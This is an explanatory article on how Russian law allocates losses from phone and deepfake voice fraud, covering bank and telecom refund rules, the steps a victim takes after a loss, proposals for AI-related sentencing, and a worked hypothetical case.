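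If someone else used her account, she has to tell the bank no later than the day after it notified her of the payment. The bank must then refund her unless it can show that she broke the rules for using her card or app, for instance by giving out a code, and that this led to the theft. If she sent the money herself, the bank can reply that the right customer gave a valid order and that it could not hear the phone call. A promise to refund everyone would also tempt some people to stage a fraud with a friend, and other customers would pay for it.

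The counterargument is that a bank can recognise a pattern across the millions of payments it sees, while the victim sees only one. Russian law partly reflects this. It treats consent obtained by deception as involuntary, and it requires a bank to refund the whole sum within 30 days if the bank sent money to an account in the central bank's database without observing the two-day hold.

Banks refunded 1.73 billion roubles in 2025, but only 3.16 million of that under this rule, according to the Bank of Russia, which attributes the small sum to banks' compliance. This is probably part of the reason. But an account enters the database only after a bank has reported it, so the first victims of a new account have no claim under the rule, however their bank behaved.

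Banks have also agreed to compensate some victims voluntarily. Zheludkov and Alekseeva write that this applies only to people who took no part in the theft and did not reveal card details, codes or passwords. They add that there are relatively few such cases.

The second package extends responsibility to phone companies. Whichever party broke the anti-fraud rules will pay, as the Bank of Russia (2026) explained on 9 June. A bank will also have to refund a customer if it detects malware on the customer's device but still lets a payment through. PLUSworld's *Banks and telecom operators to be bound to return stolen money* (2025) described a plan to make banks and phone companies pay from March 2026, a year earlier than the law now provides.

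A victim will be able to get money from a phone company only if the company failed in a specific duty, such as suspending a number after the state's anti-fraud system had identified it, and that failure led to the transfer. The bank must also have done everything required of it. The victim has to contact the bank within ten working days and needs a police decision to open a criminal case. Pepeliaev Group points out that the phone company's systems hold most of the evidence about blocked calls, so a victim may be unable to prove the failure.

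The rule also leaves out messaging services, so the people in Zeya who paid after hearing a cloned voice in a messenger would get nothing from a phone company. And if the bank and the phone company both followed the rules, a customer who sent the money personally gets no compensation (Antipov, 2026, *От детского интернета до базы IMEI*).

### What to do after a loss

1. **Ring the bank.** Use the number on the card or the official website. Ask the bank to stop the transfer if it can, alert the recipient's bank, and block cards and online access.
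2. **Isolate a suspect phone.** Anyone who installed an app for the caller should disconnect that phone from the internet and use another device for the remaining steps.
3. **Change passwords.** Start with email, because a thief can use it to reset the others. Then end unfamiliar sessions in messengers and warn contacts.
4. **Secure Gosuslugi.** Change the password, end unfamiliar sessions, and look for applications or electronic signatures that the owner did not request. Someone who can't log in can restore access at a public service centre with a passport. This is also the moment to set the ban on new loans.
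5. **Save the evidence.** Keep voice messages as original files, and photograph chats, call logs and payment details.
6. **Report to the police.** Do this the same day and keep the receipt with the registration number.
7. **Send the bank a written claim.** Ask whether the recipient was in the database when the bank made the payment.

The first call needs to happen within minutes because the holder of the receiving account, or someone with that person's card, may already be on the way to a cash machine. Changing passwords comes next if the victim gave out a code or installed an app, since the thief may still have access. Saving evidence is also urgent because in some messengers a fraudster can delete a conversation from both phones. The police report can wait an hour, but a late one gives the criminals more time to hide their traces.

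The fraud button in large banks' apps also produces an electronic statement for the police, according to the Bank of Russia. The second package adds a "red button" on Gosuslugi. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quotes Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the information policy committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He said that pressing the button would start a cooling-off period for important operations and alert the bank, the phone company and the police. Antipov adds that people will be able to report through the MAX messenger. Neither article gives a starting date for the button, and parts of the law start as late as January 2028. Victims should still call their bank first.

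Which number a victim calls matters because some fraudsters pretend to help victims of fraud. In a scheme the Bank of Russia saw spreading in 2025, a caller obtains a code from the victim and the line goes dead. A recorded voice then says the call was fraudulent. Next, the victim receives a text message about an attempted loan or a hacked Gosuslugi account, with a phone number that connects to the fraudsters.

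Recipients occasionally return stolen money. Some people in the central bank's database want to give up stolen money they received, and in February the Bank of Russia (2026) recommended a procedure for refusing such transfers and returning the money to the victims.

### Which crimes apply

Taking money by deception is fraud under Article 159 of Russia's Criminal Code, whether or not the caller used a deepfake. Fraud causing losses above 250,000 roubles counts as large-scale and carries up to six years in prison, while members of an organised group face up to ten. If a thief uses a fake face to get into an account without the owner's involvement, investigators may charge theft from a bank account instead. Breaking into a messenger account and misusing personal data are separate offences. People who hand over their bank cards for criminals to use can also face charges.

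So a fraudster with a voice clone is already a criminal. The dispute is over whether the clone should add to the punishment.

### Proposals to punish deepfakes more severely

In March 2025 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, announced a second package of anti-fraud measures, aimed at AI and at "droppers", the people who withdraw stolen money. His deputy called droppers and deepfakes "literally the top priority", according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry drafting new measures to fight fraud, incl. droppers, deepfakes* (2025). That September, PLUSworld still listed tougher liability for AI fraud among the package's 20 or so measures.

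It seems to have dropped out on the way. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Antipov and Pepeliaev Group do not mention it among the main provisions of the law that Vladimir Putin signed in June 2026. (AI does appear in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's list, but as a tool phone companies may use to detect fraudulent calls.)

Less than three weeks later, deputies from the LDPR party and two senators introduced a separate bill, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. It would add the use of AI-made video, sound or images to the Criminal Code's list of aggravating circumstances. The bill covers material that imitates a person saying or doing things they never said or did, or that shows an invented person. An aggravating circumstance gives a judge a reason to choose a heavier sentence within the existing limits but doesn't raise the maximum, so Rossiyskaya Gazeta overstated the effect when it wrote that deepfakes would simply add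 to the sentence.

The government and the Supreme Court both had reservations about the bill. The government objected that no other Russian law regulates deepfakes, so courts might apply the new term wrongly. The definition that Danil Filippov wants in the law on personal data would partly address this objection. The court said there were few criminal cases involving AI. It preferred to make deepfakes an element of particular crimes, such as fraud, which would allow parliament to set a higher maximum penalty for crimes that involve them.

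There can be "few cases" despite the ministry's figure of 4,000 victims in five months if most of the victims' complaints never reach a court, or reach one without proof that the voice was artificial.

The idea still had support in late July, when Anton Tkachev, first deputy chair of Boyarsky's committee, backed treating AI as an aggravating circumstance, according to Zvezda. On 12 August Vedomosti reported that a bill, apparently a second one, on tougher criminal liability for crimes involving AI and deepfakes had reached the Duma. There is no sign that either bill had become law by early December.

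Russia is also preparing a third anti-fraud package. Senator Nikolai Zhuravlev told Vesti in June that it should respond to deepfakes and that he hoped parliament would pass it in the autumn. Vesti reported that the digital development ministry opened a public consultation on 30 September on about 20 measures, including a database of droppers and a single place on Gosuslugi where people can review their consents to the use of personal data. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko promised to submit the package to the Duma in the autumn session.

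Zheludkov and Alekseeva want to go further and create a separate offence of making and distributing fake recordings from illegally obtained biometric data. Such an offence could let police act before anyone has lost money. It would also make these crimes visible in official statistics, although the ministry could do that by adding a box to its forms, without changing the Criminal Code. The proposal's weak point is the requirement that the data be illegally obtained. A fraudster who copies a manager's voice from a public conference video may not have broken any rule, and Zheludkov and Alekseeva themselves cite the view that Russian law doesn't directly forbid using someone's speech to create a similar voice.

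The case for relying on existing fraud law is stronger, at least once the money is gone. The victim's loss is the same whether the caller used a deepfake or was a human mimic. Heavier sentences also affect only the people police catch, who are often couriers and droppers who may not know that anyone used a deepfake. If parliament does want a special rule, the Supreme Court's version has the advantage of tying it to a specific harm.

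### Proving that a fake was used

For ordinary fraud, investigators have to show that the caller lied, that the victim paid because of the lie, and that the accused was connected with the scheme. They don't have to establish how the caller produced the voice. If the victim thought she was talking to her son, his testimony and phone records may be enough to show that he never made the call.

To prove an aggravating circumstance based on deepfakes, investigators would also need to show that AI made or altered the material, that it imitated the person saying something they had not said, and that the accused knew this when taking part. A score from detection software is weak evidence that AI was used, because detectors can do badly on unfamiliar recordings. A suspect's computer with samples of the son's voice, an account with a cloning service and the finished message would be far better evidence.

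An expert can learn much more from the original file of a voice message than from a recording of it playing through a loudspeaker. A live call leaves little to examine, and a defence lawyer could argue that a voice converted during the call isn't covered by the July bill, which refers to recordings, images and "other audiovisual materials".

### A transfer of 500,000 roubles

Suppose Nina, who is 67, gets an ordinary phone call on a Tuesday.

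- **13:50.** Her son's voice says he has caused an accident. A "lawyer" takes over and dictates an account number.
- **14:08.** Her bank's app warns that the payment is unusual. The lawyer has told her to expect this, so she confirms.
- **14:10.** The recipient is not in the central bank's database, and the bank sends 500,000 roubles.
- **15:10.** Her son rings about something else.
- **15:12.** She calls the number on her card. The bank blocks her online access and alerts the recipient's bank.
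- **15:25.** At the clerk's request, she confirms the fraud report and receives the statement for the police.
- **15:40.** She photographs the call log and writes down what each caller said, while she still remembers it.
- **16:30.** She reports the fraud at a police station and gets a receipt.
- **Wednesday morning.** She gives the bank a written claim.

Nina's bank can't simply take the money back from someone else's account. If the money is still there at 15:12, the recipient's bank may be able to restrict the account. If the dropper withdrew it at 14:30, her call is too late to save the 500,000 roubles, but it protects the rest of her savings and may help get the dropper's account into the database before the next victim pays.

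Small changes to the story make a large difference to the result.

| What was different | Likely result for Nina |
|---|---|
| The recipient was in the database and the bank held the transfer | She cancels it at 15:12 and loses nothing |
| The recipient was in the database but the bank paid at once | The bank owes her 500,000 roubles |
| The recipient was not in the database and the money has gone | The bank probably owes her nothing |
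| The call came after 1 March 2027 and the bank used the six-hour hold | She cancels it at 15:12 and loses nothing |
| The call came after 1 March 2027 from a number the phone company should have blocked | The company may owe her the money if she meets the other conditions |
| The call came after 1 March 2027 through a messenger | She has no claim against a phone company |

In the third case, Nina can still sue the account holder for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money without a legal right to it. She can do this before the police find the person who imitated her son, but she needs the account holder's name, which the police can get from the bank. She will recover money only if the account holder has the means to pay.
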